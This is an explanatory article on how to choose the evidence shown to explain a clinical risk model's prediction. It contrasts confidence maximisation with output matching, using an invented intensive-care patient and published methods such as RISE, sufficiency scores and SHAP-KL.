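# Faithfulness versus confidence maximisation as criteria for explaining a model's prediction

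## What it means to explain one risk prediction by a few pieces of evidence

Faithfulness and confidence maximisation are criteria for choosing which parts of a model's input to show a person as the explanation of a prediction. The choice arises when the input is too long to read and somebody will act on the output. In intensive care, a typical case, one day produces hourly vital signs, laboratory values and pages of radiology text. A model reduces them to a single risk of death, and an explanation shows the doctor a few fragments from the record. Researchers disagree about which fragments to show. This matters because two criteria can pick different fragments for the same patient and leave different impressions of how ill the patient is.

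### From a patient's record to a probability

A clinical risk model estimates the chance that a patient has a disease or will suffer some later event. It may be a classical regression or a neural network. Its estimate often directly informs a decision. For example, *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) mentions the traditional practice of selecting people for intervention once their ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease reaches 20%.

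Many of these models do their arithmetic in log-odds. If p is the probability of death, the odds of death are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

A probability of 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of zero, and anything less likely than not has negative log-odds. The scale has no upper or lower limit, so a model can add up any number of contributions and still end with a probability between 0 and 1. However, the effect of a given step in log-odds on the probability depends on the starting point. Adding 1.6 to log-odds of −2.0 raises a patient's probability from 0.119 to 0.401, while adding 1.6 to log-odds of 3.0 raises it only from 0.953 to 0.990.

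In an invented example, the model scores a patient by starting from a baseline, the output it would give with no information about the patient, and adding one contribution for each of five findings.

| Finding | Contribution to the log-odds of death |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.0 |
| High lactate (a sign that tissues lack oxygen) | +1.6 |
| Low blood pressure | +1.2 |
| Age | +0.7 |
| Normal consciousness | −0.9 |
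| Good urine output | −0.4 |
| Total | +0.2 |

Log-odds of 0.2 correspond to a probability of 0.550, so the model gives this patient a 55% risk of death. The baseline alone corresponds to a probability of 0.119, which is realistic for intensive care. In the main data set that *Tree-of-Evidence* (Nnamdi, Marteau and colleagues, 2026) uses to test a method for selecting evidence, 11.5% of patients died in hospital.

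The model assigns probabilities to two classes, death and survival, and predicts the more probable one. Its confidence is the probability of the predicted class. For the invented patient, the model predicts death with a confidence of only 0.550. Confidence can be high even when the risk of death is low. Nnamdi and colleagues describe a patient whose predicted probability of death was 0.0005, so the model predicted survival with a confidence of 0.9995.

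Calibration is a property of a model across many patients, namely the agreement between its predicted probabilities and how often the outcome occurs. Van Calster and colleagues give the example that if a well-calibrated model estimates a 10% risk for a group of patients, about 10 in 100 of them have or develop the event. They distinguish calibration from discrimination, which is the ability to give higher risks to patients who have the event than to those who do not. A model can rank patients well and still overestimate every patient's risk.

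Researchers studying explanation sometimes use "calibration" more loosely. Nnamdi and colleagues use it for how close the probability a model gives from a few selected pieces of evidence is to the one it gives from the full record. This is a different quantity, and it need not reflect what happens to patients, because a selection can exactly reproduce a badly wrong probability.

### Explaining a model that already exists

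Some models need no separate explanation. In a small decision tree, for example, a reader can follow the branches from the patient's data to the prediction. Most neural networks can't be read this way, so researchers use post-hoc explanations, which account for a prediction after the model has been trained and without changing it. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Yang, Du and Hu, 2019) combines this distinction with another, between global explanations of how a model works overall and local explanations of what it did with a single input. A few fragments of one patient's record, chosen to explain that patient's predicted risk of death, are a local post-hoc explanation.

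An explanation can convince a reader without showing what drove the model's prediction. In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to its users and faithfulness as its ability to reflect the model's logic. A doctor might accept "low blood pressure" as the reason for a patient's high predicted risk even though the model relied mainly on age. Yang and colleagues warn that designers who focus too much on user satisfaction may produce explanations that persuade people without interpreting the system.

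### Running the model on part of a record

Testing whether a fragment matters requires knowing what the model would output with only that fragment, or with everything except it. This is usually done by masking, which means hiding part of the input and running the model on the rest. Evidence units are the pieces that are shown or hidden as a whole. Nnamdi and colleagues use 24 hourly summaries of vital signs and laboratory values, and chunks of radiology report about three sentences long.

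Most models require a value for every input, so masking an input means choosing what to put in its place. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compared 26 explanation methods that depend on removing inputs and found a wide range of conventions. Some methods replace the missing input with zero. Others use a default value, such as grey for the pixels of an image, or average the model's output over many values that the input might have had. Others use a model trained with missing inputs. The difference matters when the replacement is zero, because an ordinary model may treat a blood pressure of zero as a real and alarming measurement, whereas a model trained with missing inputs can learn that zero means "unknown".

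*Tree-of-Evidence* replaces the hidden hours with zeros and leaves the hidden text chunks out of the average that represents the reports. The search cannot select or hide findings from the chest X-ray and the electrocardiogram, which stay visible as background on the patient. The model then computes one log-odds value from the visible hours and another from the visible text, adds the two and converts the sum into a probability.

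For the invented patient, each finding is one evidence unit, and hiding a unit sets its contribution to the log-odds to zero. With only lactate visible, the log-odds are −2.0 + 1.6 = −0.4, a probability of 0.401. With only lactate hidden, they are 0.2 − 1.6 = −1.4, a probability of 0.198.

Real models are rarely as simple as the invented one, where a finding's effect is the same whatever else is visible. In a neural network, the effect of one unit can depend on the others. Nnamdi and colleagues give a clinical reason to expect this: a radiologist's note of fluid in the lungs changes the meaning of a later fall in blood oxygen.

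### Scoring every feature and selecting a set

Covert and colleagues divide the methods they compared by the form of the result. Feature attribution gives every input a score for its influence on the output. The best-known attribution methods are LIME, which fits a simple additive model to the original model's outputs on many altered copies of the input, and SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature over the possible combinations of other features already present. Feature selection returns a set of influential inputs without scores.

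Attribution suits a reader who can take in the whole list of scores. Edin and colleagues study software that suggests billing and diagnosis codes for a hospital stay, where scores on the words of the notes help a human reviewer find the passage behind each code. A doctor could also read the whole table above, since it has only five findings. With 24 hours of measurements and 20 chunks of text, somebody has to cut the list, and the scores don't determine where to cut it, or even from which end. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) points out that one set of scores yields many possible explanations, depending on whether one shows the top one, five or ten per cent of features.

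The same difficulty arises with the invented patient. Suppose the doctor will look at three findings. Ranking the contributions by how strongly they push towards death gives lactate, blood pressure and age. Ranking them by size, regardless of direction, gives lactate, blood pressure and normal consciousness, because the contribution of normal consciousness is larger than that of age (0.9 against 0.7). With only the second set of findings, the log-odds of death are −0.1 and the probability is 0.475, so the model would predict survival.

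An alternative is to run the model on each candidate set and judge the set as a whole. Five findings taken three at a time give only ten sets, few enough to try them all. But choosing five units from 24 hours and 20 text chunks allows 1,086,008 sets, so Nnamdi and colleagues build their sets one unit at a time and keep only the eight most promising partial sets at each step.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

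Two formulas recur whenever researchers evaluate an evidence set, the units that an explanation shows. Their standard source is DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text data sets in which human annotators have marked the passages that support each answer. Both formulas follow the probability of one class, the class that the model predicts on the full input:

sufficiency = confidence on the full input − confidence on the evidence set alone

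comprehensiveness = confidence on the full input − confidence with the evidence set removed

Sufficiency is the drop in confidence when only the chosen evidence is kept, so a small score is good and means that this evidence nearly supports the prediction by itself. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the chosen evidence is removed. A large score is good here because it indicates that the model relied on that evidence. Lactate alone has a sufficiency of 0.550 − 0.401 = 0.149 and a comprehensiveness of 0.550 − 0.198 = 0.352. It supports a fair part of the prediction by itself, and confidence falls by more than half without it.

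Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means the model's confidence rose when the supposed evidence was removed, which DeYoung and colleagues call counter-intuitive if that evidence was the reason for the prediction. Negative sufficiency means the model's confidence is higher on the fragment than on the whole record. For methods that score individual words, the benchmark first selects the top-ranked words, as many as human annotators marked on average in that data set.

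Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, use "sufficiency" in a different sense, to compare predictions across cases. If "contains a zebra" explains why a model labelled one photograph as savannah, they measure how often the model gives the same label to other photographs with a zebra in them. Their measure involves no masking, and its values are not comparable with the benchmark's.

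### Two selections for the same patient

Confidence maximisation chooses the evidence set on which the model is most confident in its predicted class. For the invented patient that class is death, so with three units to show, the criterion picks the three findings that raise the risk:

lactate, blood pressure, age: −2.0 + 1.6 + 1.2 + 0.7 = 1.5, a probability of 0.818

Output matching chooses the set on which the model's probabilities come closest to those it gives on the full input. Here the target is 0.550, and of the ten possible sets the closest is:

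lactate, blood pressure, urine output: −2.0 + 1.6 + 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.4, a probability of 0.599

The fidelity error is the absolute difference between the probability on a set and the probability on the full input. It is 0.268 for the set with age and 0.049 for the set with urine output. Nnamdi and colleagues measure this difference in probability rather than log-odds, partly because a large shift in log-odds barely changes the risk when the probability is near 0 or 1, and because the result can be read directly as a shift in percentage points of mortality.

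Both selections contain lactate and blood pressure, but one adds age and the other adds urine output. Their probabilities differ because of what they leave out. The set with age omits normal consciousness and good urine output, which together contribute −1.3 to the log-odds, so all the reassuring evidence is missing and the risk rises steeply. The set with urine output omits age (+0.7) and normal consciousness (−0.9), which nearly cancel, so hiding both moves the log-odds by only 0.2. The closest match therefore includes urine output, the smallest contribution in the table, and omits two larger ones.

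These figures assume that hidden units contribute zero. Masking could instead replace a hidden consciousness score with a typical one, which contributes −0.5 to the log-odds in this model. Lactate, blood pressure and age would then give log-odds of 1.0 and a probability of 0.731, even though the patient and the findings shown would be the same.

A doctor who sees a patient's lactate, blood pressure and age sees the case for expecting death. If urine output replaces age, the picture is mixed, which matches the model's prediction of 55%. Both sets of evidence are true of the patient, and the same model produced the probability for each, so choosing between them requires deciding what the evidence should achieve.

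One view is that an explanation should select the evidence that most raises the model's confidence, within the allowed number of units, so that the reader sees the strongest support for the prediction. Several of the image methods compared by Covert and colleagues do this by searching for a small region that is enough by itself to give the class a high score.

Another answer is that the evidence should reproduce the model's probability, including its uncertainty. Jethani and colleagues argue for methods that keep the probabilities of all the classes close to their values on the full input. A single number fixes both probabilities when there are two classes, but with more classes the comparison needs a measure of distance between whole distributions. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate.

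The remaining answer is that an explanation should describe how the model reached its output. Dasgupta and colleagues write that explanations should "accurately reflect the classifier's inner workings", and Yang and colleagues value faithful explanations because they capture the system's decision-making process. For the invented patient, the model adds a baseline and five contributions, so an explanation of this kind has to convey that sum, regardless of the probability the displayed findings would give on their own.

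## The case for showing the evidence that makes the model most confident

People who receive a prediction often ask why the model chose that class. A doctor wants to know why it predicts death, or the user of an image classifier why it finds a cow in a photograph of sheep. Confidence maximisation shows them the part of the input that most strongly supports the class. Several of its best-known methods date from 2017 and 2018, when researchers wanted to see which part of a picture a network was using. Related methods now exist for tabular data and event logs.

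### The smallest region that is enough

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, define the important part of an image as either the smallest region that alone allows a confident classification (the smallest sufficient region) or the smallest region whose removal prevents one (the smallest destroying region). These definitions correspond to the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores, but the method searches for a region that does well, whereas the scores grade a region already chosen.

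The two regions can differ greatly in size. In a photograph of seals, the smallest sufficient region contains only one animal, with part of its face and its whiskers, and the classifier is over 90% confident that the region shows a seal. The destroying region is much larger because it has to cover all the evidence for seals. Dabkowski and Gal concede that even a person would struggle to recognise the seal from the small region. They therefore look for a region that performs well on both definitions.

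To find it quickly, they train a second network, which takes an image and a class c and produces a mask M. Mask values run from 0 (hide) to 1 (keep). Training minimises this quantity:

L(M) = λ₁ · TV(M) + λ₂ · AV(M) − ln f_c(kept) + λ₃ · f_c(removed)^λ₄

Here f_c(kept) is the classifier's probability for class c with only the chosen region visible, and f_c(removed) is its probability with that region hidden. The researchers set the values of λ by hand. The four terms do the following:

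- TV(M), the total variation, adds up the squared differences between neighbouring mask values, so it favours smooth masks. A ragged mask can fool the classifier by itself. In one example, a mask whose effect a person can barely see stops the network from recognising a tabby cat.
- AV(M) is the average mask value. It grows with the area kept, so it favours small regions.
- −ln f_c(kept) falls as the class becomes more probable on the kept region.
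- f_c(removed)^λ₄ falls as the class becomes less probable on the rest of the image. With λ₄ at 0.3, the value in the main experiments, a leftover probability of 0.01 still counts as 0.25, so training continues to push it down.

The formula does not include the classifier's probability on the full image. Suppose the model gives a class 55% on the full image. The loss from the third term is 0.598 for a region that reproduces the 55%, but only 0.201 for a region that reaches 81.8%. Training therefore favours the second region, however low the model's confidence was on the full image.

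Hiding part of an image can also add evidence. Dabkowski and Gal give the example of filling the hidden part with green, which the classifier may treat as grass and so as evidence for an animal that often stands on grass, such as a giraffe. During training they therefore fill the hidden part with either a blurred copy of the image or a random colour with noise, chosen at random.

Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, compared many variants of this approach, partly with medical diagnosis in mind. The best masks came from combining two aims, making the classifier give the correct class a high probability on the kept region and leaving it as undecided as possible about the rest. However, they chose the best variant by how well its masks located objects that people had outlined. This is good evidence that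 a mask covers the object but weaker evidence that it explains the model's prediction.

### Averaging over random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, avoid both the search and the second network. They hide random parts of an image many times, record the probability of the class each time, and score each pixel by the average probability over the masks that kept it:

score of pixel i for class c = average of f_c(masked image) over the masks that keep i

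A pixel gets a high score if the model tends to stay confident when that pixel is visible. To make each mask, the method enlarges and smooths a coarse grid of kept and hidden cells, then shifts it by a random distance. Masking every pixel independently would require far more samples and could again fool the classifier.

The invented patient has only 32 possible masks, so the exact averages are easy to compute. The last column below is the average risk with the finding kept minus the average risk with it hidden.

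| Finding | RISE score for death | Kept minus hidden |
|---|---|---|
| High lactate | 0.479 | +0.294 |
| Low blood pressure | 0.439 | +0.216 |
| Age | 0.393 | +0.124 |
| Good urine output | 0.296 | −0.070 |
| Normal consciousness | 0.252 | −0.160 |

The three findings that RISE scores highest are the same three that confidence maximisation selected. The two methods may differ when a model's inputs interact, because RISE scores units one at a time without searching for the best set.

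The RISE scores of the two reassuring findings are also positive, because an average probability can't be negative. *BOREx* (Kikuchi, Uchida and colleagues, 2022) uses a refinement that scores each pixel by the difference in the last column. Normal consciousness then gets a negative score, since hiding it raises the predicted risk of death. A full map now shows the opposing evidence, but a reader who sees only the top three findings still sees none of it.

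### Guaranteeing the decision

A related family of methods identifies features that are enough to determine the model's decision. An abductive explanation is a set of features that guarantees the model's predicted class whatever values the other features take, and no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee. This strong guarantee tends to produce long explanations.

Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, study a weaker version called a probabilistic abductive explanation. This is a set of features which, when fixed at their actual values, keeps the model's class the same for at least a fraction T of the inputs that share those values, and which has no smaller subset that does so. Their example is a small decision tree with three features and T = 0.7. Fixing feature 3 alone preserves the class in 14 of 20 cases, exactly meeting the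 threshold. Fixing only feature 1 or only feature 2 preserves it in a fraction 0.6 or 0.5625 of cases, respectively, but fixing both raises this to 0.75.

The same prediction therefore has two valid explanations that share no features. The order of the search can determine which one a user sees. An algorithm that starts with all three features and tries to drop feature 3 first will end with features 1 and 2, even though feature 3 alone is also enough.

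Anchors (Ribeiro et al., 2018) gives a similar guarantee in the form of an if-then rule. It looks for conditions under which the model predicts the same class for a high share of altered copies of the case. In *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, Amoukou and Brunel (2021) object that Anchors handles only classification, needs discrete variables, is unstable and tends to use more variables than necessary.

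Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, draw the hidden values from a model of the real data, so that the altered cases are realistic. They distinguish two measures of a set of features. The same-decision probability is the chance that the model's decision stays the same once the hidden values are filled in. The expected prediction is the model's average output over those values. Their method maximises the expected prediction:

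choose the set z of at most k features with the highest EP(z)

If several sets tie, the method chooses the one whose values are most likely to occur together. The method is a form of confidence maximisation that averages over plausible values instead of using a single masked input.

One of their reasons is computational, since exact same-decision probabilities are hard to calculate even for simple models. They also prove that, for a case the model classifies as positive, a high expected prediction puts a floor under the guarantee:

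same-decision probability > (expected prediction − cut-off) / (highest possible prediction − cut-off)

The cut-off is the probability at which the model switches class, and the highest possible prediction is the largest output the model can give with the chosen features fixed.

In an experiment on 50 handwritten digits, each a 3 or a 5, Anchors had a precision target of 0.95, but its explanations preserved the decision with an average probability of only 0.66. Pixel sets of the same size, chosen to maximise the expected prediction, reached 0.86, and sets of ten pixels reached 0.99. The comparison somewhat favours maximising the expected prediction, because both methods were measured on the data model which that method uses. On census records with 11 features, the gap disappeared. Anchors reached 0.98 with about two features, and sets of matching size chosen by expected prediction reached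 0.97.

### Keeping a label and raising its probability

The invented patient shows where these methods' targets differ. Suppose each hidden finding is equally likely to count in full or to contribute nothing.

| Findings shown | Share of cases still predicted as death | Average risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate, blood pressure | 0.750 | 0.613 |
| Lactate, blood pressure, urine output | 0.750 | 0.569 |
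| Lactate, blood pressure, age | 1.000 | 0.691 |

With T = 0.7, lactate and blood pressure are enough to keep the label, so a method that only has to keep it shows just those two. A method that shows three features and maximises the expected prediction adds age. Showing urine output would bring the average risk closer to the model's 55%, but neither method would select it, because it lowers that average and leaves the share of preserved decisions unchanged.

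In image models with many classes, the gap can be very large, because a class can rank first with a very low probability. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, analyse a photograph that a network labels "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. A tiny set of pixels is enough to keep the label, but with a confidence of only 0.04. A larger set gives a confidence of 0.757, and removing that set from the image changes the label to "toilet seat". Reproducing the original 0.6 takes 82% of the image. The network also assigns the label "washbasin" to the pixels that lower the confidence when they are its only input, so evidence can support a class by itself and still reduce the model's confidence when combined with other evidence.

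In another of their images, a small set of pixels from a photograph of a ladybug is enough to keep the label "ladybug". Adding at most 20 more pixels from the photograph changes the label to "adolescent newt", although the full photograph is labelled "ladybug". A set of inputs that is sufficient when all the others are hidden may therefore stop being sufficient when a few more are revealed. The probabilistic methods reduce this risk by testing many settings of the hidden inputs.

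For numerical outputs, Amoukou and Brunel instead count a prediction as preserved if the new output stays within a set distance of the old one. If we want to explain the model's 55% risk estimate rather than the label "death", a sufficient explanation in this sense has to keep the risk near 55%, which makes it a form of output matching with a tolerance.

### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on images tends to favour explanations that preserve the model's classification. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), for example, defines a sufficient explanation as a minimal set of pixels that preserves the classification, and a complete explanation as one whose removal also changes it. It uses these sets to generate counterfactuals, which are altered images that receive a different classification. Kelly and Chockler also give a tumour finding on an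 MRI scan as an example of a decision that needs explaining, and their method takes about six seconds per image on a standard network. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) uses minimal pixel sets to compare how much of an image different models need. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation for object detectors, still includes RISE among the available methods.

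Some training objectives still maximise confidence directly, sometimes under another name. In *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring*, Bassan, Gur and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict the next step in a process, such as a loan application, and to output a short sufficient explanation with each prediction. Their "faithfulness loss" compares the prediction on the selected features with the class predicted on the full input. Because the target is that class rather than its probability on the full input, the loss keeps falling as the selected features push the probability towards 1. The network's explanations were sufficient more often than those of Anchors, but the tests used event logs from banking and IT support, so they provide little evidence about medicine.

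### What supportive evidence is good for

The most direct argument for these methods is that they answer the user's question. Someone who wants to know why a network labelled an image "cow" needs to see what looked like a cow, and evidence against that label is irrelevant. The argument also applies in medicine when a fixed cut-off determines treatment. If a clinic treats everyone above a 20% risk, the useful explanation shows what puts this patient above 20%.

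The case for maximising confidence is weaker when the probability itself guides the decision. Wang and colleagues reject the same-decision probability because it treats a prediction just above the cut-off like one of 0.99. They observe that doctors care more about the odds of cancer than about a binary decision. This is a reason to keep track of the model's confidence, but less clearly a reason to raise it. A method that maximises confidence can return equally convincing evidence for a patient at 55% and for one at 99%.

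Supportive evidence can also be short, which makes the explanation quick to check. Izza and colleagues justify the threshold T by the cognitive limits of human decision-makers, and on one type of neural network their explanations were between one third and two thirds shorter than strict abductive ones. On Wang and colleagues' census data, a strict guarantee required 39% of the features on average, while 18% gave a same-decision probability of 0.95. Anyone can also verify such an explanation by running the model on the selected part of the input.

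This argument is weaker than it seems. Bassan and colleagues call the link between size and interpretability a widely held belief, and Kelly and Chockler explicitly do not claim that their small pixel sets are easier to interpret. The seal example shows that a region can be enough for the classifier and still be nearly unreadable. And because one prediction can have several valid explanations, a doctor cannot check the prediction by checking just one of them. In the decision tree above, someone who confirmed feature 3 would learn nothing about features 1 and 2.

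The case is much stronger in discovery. Jethani and colleagues prove that explanations of this kind can make a class look more likely than it is, but they accept that focusing on one class is sometimes an advantage. Their example is a model that predicts which molecules inhibit the growth of a bacterium. A chemist trying to design better inhibitors wants to know which parts of a molecule raise the probability of inhibition, and a balanced account of one molecule's probability would be a distraction. Something similar may be true of a network they mention that predicts diabetes from an electrocardiogram, although practitioners don't yet know which part of the signal carries the information.

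However, researchers working on discovery choose one class in advance and use it for every molecule or patient, whereas a bedside explanation is usually for whichever class the model predicts for that patient. The chemist can also test a suggested fragment in the laboratory, but the doctor has to act on the prediction. The merits that Jethani and colleagues describe therefore don't automatically transfer to explaining a single patient's risk. They add that how best to evaluate explanations of one class remains an open question.

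Supportive evidence can also expose mistakes. In the photograph of sheep, RISE shows that the evidence for "cow" comes from the one black sheep, and Petsiuk and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few black sheep. In a picture of two birds, the same network gives "person" a probability of 39%, and most of the evidence for that label is on the left-hand bird. Wang and colleagues show misclassified digits and say that a reader can guess from the selected pixels alone that the model will err.

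Maximisation has the advantage of giving an upper limit. If the best three findings raise the probability only to 0.6, no other three can raise it higher, and the reader learns that no set that small strongly supports the prediction. A set chosen to match the model's output can't show this. The limit is exact only if the search covers every set, and most methods search approximately.

The reverse inference fails, because the best three findings for the invented patient reach 0.818 even though the model was nearly undecided. The image examples also work only if the reader can see at once that the region shows a sheep. Lactate, blood pressure and age are plausible reasons to expect death whether or not the prediction is right, so a doctor can't spot an error the same way. If the model underrated the patient's normal consciousness, that finding would be missing from the display.

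### A second explanation for the other class

Defenders of class-dependent methods can answer the charge of one-sidedness by explaining the other class as well, which these methods make easy. Dabkowski and Gal's masking network takes the class as an input, and for a picture of a cat and a dog it produces one mask for "Egyptian cat" and another for "beagle". At first the network always picked out the dominant object, whichever class was requested, so they supplied a false class in 30% of training cases and penalised any region it kept in those cases. With RISE, one set of masked images serves every class, because each run of the model returns a probability for every class.

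Jethani and colleagues agree that anyone who uses a class-dependent method should read the explanations for all the classes. But the user then has to compare the explanations and reduce them to one judgement, which the researchers call a significant and perhaps unrealistic cognitive burden. They raise this as a concern for future research and did not test it on users.

With two classes the burden is lighter, but the invented patient shows that some difficulty remains. The strongest evidence for survival, with up to three findings allowed, is normal consciousness and good urine output. With only those two visible, the log-odds of death are −3.3 and the probability of survival is 0.964. The doctor now sees all five findings, which is a real improvement, divided into a case for death at 0.818 and a case for survival at 0.964. The survival case looks stronger, even though the model predicts death,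 because the baseline gives survival a probability of 0.881 before any findings are included. Printing the model's 55% probability of death beside the two lists would correct that impression.

The second list also takes up space. If the doctor has time for only three findings, someone must decide how many to take from each list. Taking the top two findings for death and the top one for survival gives the same set as ranking all the contributions by size. The risk from that set is much closer to 55% than the 81.8% from the one-sided set, but it falls on the survival side of the cut-off.

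## The case for reproducing the model's own probability

A doctor who gets one list of evidence for death and another for survival still has to weigh them. Output matching weighs the evidence while selecting it, by looking for a set on which the model's probabilities stay close to those on the full input. Jethani and colleagues argue for it with three lemmas, two new explanation methods and tests on three clinical data sets.

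They illustrate the problem with two hypothetical patients. The first has a 55% chance of readmission, and the discharge summary says that the patient "denies chest pain". If an explanation leaves out the word "denies", the chance may appear to be 80%. The second patient has a predicted mortality of 52%. A clinician starting a shift has no time to read all the notes, so they read only the highlighted passages. If the highlighting favours evidence for death, the clinician misses findings that lower the risk and could have changed the patient's care.

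The problem in the first illustration depends on the size of the evidence unit. A method that shows or hides single words can separate "denies" from "chest pain", but a method that works with three-sentence chunks usually can't. Larger units don't prevent the problem in the second patient's case, because a method can still omit a whole chunk of reassuring findings.

### Explanations that change with the class

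A class-dependent method takes an input x and a class c and returns scores e(x, c) that differ for at least some classes. LIME and SHAP are class-dependent, as are Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score features by how sensitive the model's output is to small changes. A class-independent method returns scores e(x) that depend only on the input.

A distribution-aware method is a class-independent method that measures how far the probabilities of all the classes move when part of the input is hidden or altered, and that prefers small movements:

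prefer small D( F(y | x) ‖ r(y | h(x)) )

Here F(y | x) is the distribution of the outcome y given the full input, h(x) is the altered input, r is the distribution given that altered input, and D measures the distance between the two distributions. Nobody knows the true F, so in practice these methods use a model's estimate.

Under these definitions, a method that always explains the model's predicted class counts as class-independent, even though it need not consider the other classes. It obtains the predicted class from x, so its scores depend on x alone. Confidence maximisation at the bedside is one such method.

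### Label leakage

Label leakage occurs when the selected features predict the true outcome better, on average, than the full input does. Jethani and colleagues measure prediction by the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. It is zero for a perfect prediction and falls as the prediction gets worse. Their first lemma states that, for some data and some class-dependent method that explains the true class:

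average of ln F(y | features shown) > average of ln F(y | x)

The proof is an example with two features. The first, x1, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the second, x2, is always 0.5, and the outcome is class 1 with probability (x1 + x2) / 2. The method shows only the feature that gives the true class the higher probability.

When x1 = 0.2, the full input gives class 1 a probability of (0.2 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.35. If the true outcome is class 1, the method shows only x2. Because x2 is the same in every case, it carries no information, and the probability of class 1 rises to its overall average of 0.50. If the true outcome is class 0, the method shows x1, and class 0 keeps its full-input probability of 0.65. Over all values of x1, the average log-likelihood of the true class rises from about −0.65 to about −0.55.

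The improvement comes entirely from hiding x1 when it counts against the true outcome. Anyone who knew this rule could infer the outcome from which feature was shown.

Label leakage in this strict sense can't happen at the bedside, because nobody knows the outcome yet. It can happen when researchers test explanation methods on old records and use the recorded outcome to choose which class to explain. A method may then score well because its explanation contains information about that outcome.

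### Why leakage disappears on average

The second lemma states that no class-independent method can leak in this way, whatever the data. The argument follows the order in which information flows:

outcome y → input x → features shown

The explanation is a function of the input alone. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, states that processing a piece of data can't increase the information it carries about something else:

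I(x; y) ≥ I(features shown; y)

I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The features shown carry no more information about the outcome than the full input does, so they leave at least as much uncertainty, and the average log-likelihood of the outcome given those features can't be higher. This holds even for a reader who draws conclusions from the choice of features, because the method also computed that choice from x. The argument doesn't apply to the example with x1 and x2, because there the outcome influenced the choice.

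The lemma assumes the true probabilities. A model that estimates them imperfectly can do slightly better on part of the input than on all of it, because its errors are smaller on that part.

### A predicted class that looks too likely

Using the predicted class instead of the true one therefore removes leakage on average. The third lemma shows that it doesn't protect individual patients. For some method that explains the predicted class ŷ, and some input x:

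F(ŷ | features shown) > F(ŷ | x)

This example has three classes and two binary features. Feature x1 equals 1 in 80% of cases and x2 in 50%. Class 1 is certain when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. Otherwise its probability is 0.5, and the other two classes share the rest. The model always predicts class 1. The method shows x1 when x1 = 1 and x2 when x1 = 0.

| x1 | x2 | Share of cases | Class 1, full input | Feature shown | Class 1, that feature alone |
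|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | x1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | x1 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | x2 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | x2 | 0.90 |

In half of the cases, the predicted class looks more likely than it is. In the last row, a probability of 0.50 appears as 0.90. The average log-likelihood nevertheless falls from −0.62 to −0.85, as the second lemma requires, because the overconfident cases lose more log-likelihood than they gain. A test that reports only an average could miss the inflation.

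The lemma proves only that such methods exist, so it is weak evidence about LIME or SHAP in ordinary use. It is much stronger evidence about confidence maximisation, because that criterion overstates the prediction whenever any permitted set gives a higher confidence than the full record, as happened with the invented patient.

The lemmas also describe what someone would conclude from the displayed features alone. A clinician who also sees the model's 52% probability may give less weight to one-sided evidence.

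### From a test score to SHAP-KL

To compare methods, Jethani and colleagues reveal the top n% of features in each case, increase n from 0 to 100, and plot the average log-likelihood of the true outcome. They call the area under this curve iAUC, and higher values are better. They compute the likelihoods with a second model, the surrogate, which they train on randomly masked inputs before looking at any explanations, so it can't adapt to a particular method.

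The best evidence set under this score follows from a short calculation. If the method doesn't know the outcome, each outcome y will occur with probability F(y | x), so the expected log-likelihood for a set s is:

Σ F(y | x) · ln F(y | s)

Subtracting Σ F(y | x) · ln F(y | x), which is the same for every set, doesn't change which set is best. The result is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D_KL(full ‖ s) = Σ F(y | x) · ln( F(y | x) / F(y | s) )

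The best set is therefore the one with the smallest divergence from the full-input distribution, and the best ranking of features minimises this divergence averaged over all n. This formal case for output matching depends only on the decision to judge explanations by the log-likelihood, not on any view about what explanations are for.

For each outcome, the divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities and weights it by the full-input probability. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, interpret it as the average number of extra bits needed to describe outcomes using a code designed for the wrong distribution. For the invented patient, using natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.19 for the set with age and 0.005 for the set with urine output. A set that gave survival a probability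 of 0.001 would have a divergence of 2.4, because the measure heavily penalises evidence that nearly rules out an outcome to which the model gives substantial probability.

*An Imprecise SHAP as a Tool for Explaining the Class Probability Distributions* (2021), which had already considered using this divergence inside SHAP, points out that swapping the two distributions generally changes the result.

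SHAP-KL turns the divergence into a score for each feature. Ordinary SHAP values a set of features by the model's output for one class. SHAP-KL instead uses:

v(s) = −D_KL(full ‖ s)

The maximum of v is zero, which the full input always reaches. A feature's score is its average effect on v, as in ordinary SHAP, with every set size counting equally. Watson and colleagues trace the idea to the training loss of INVASE, an earlier method that selects features by minimising this divergence plus a penalty for each feature used.

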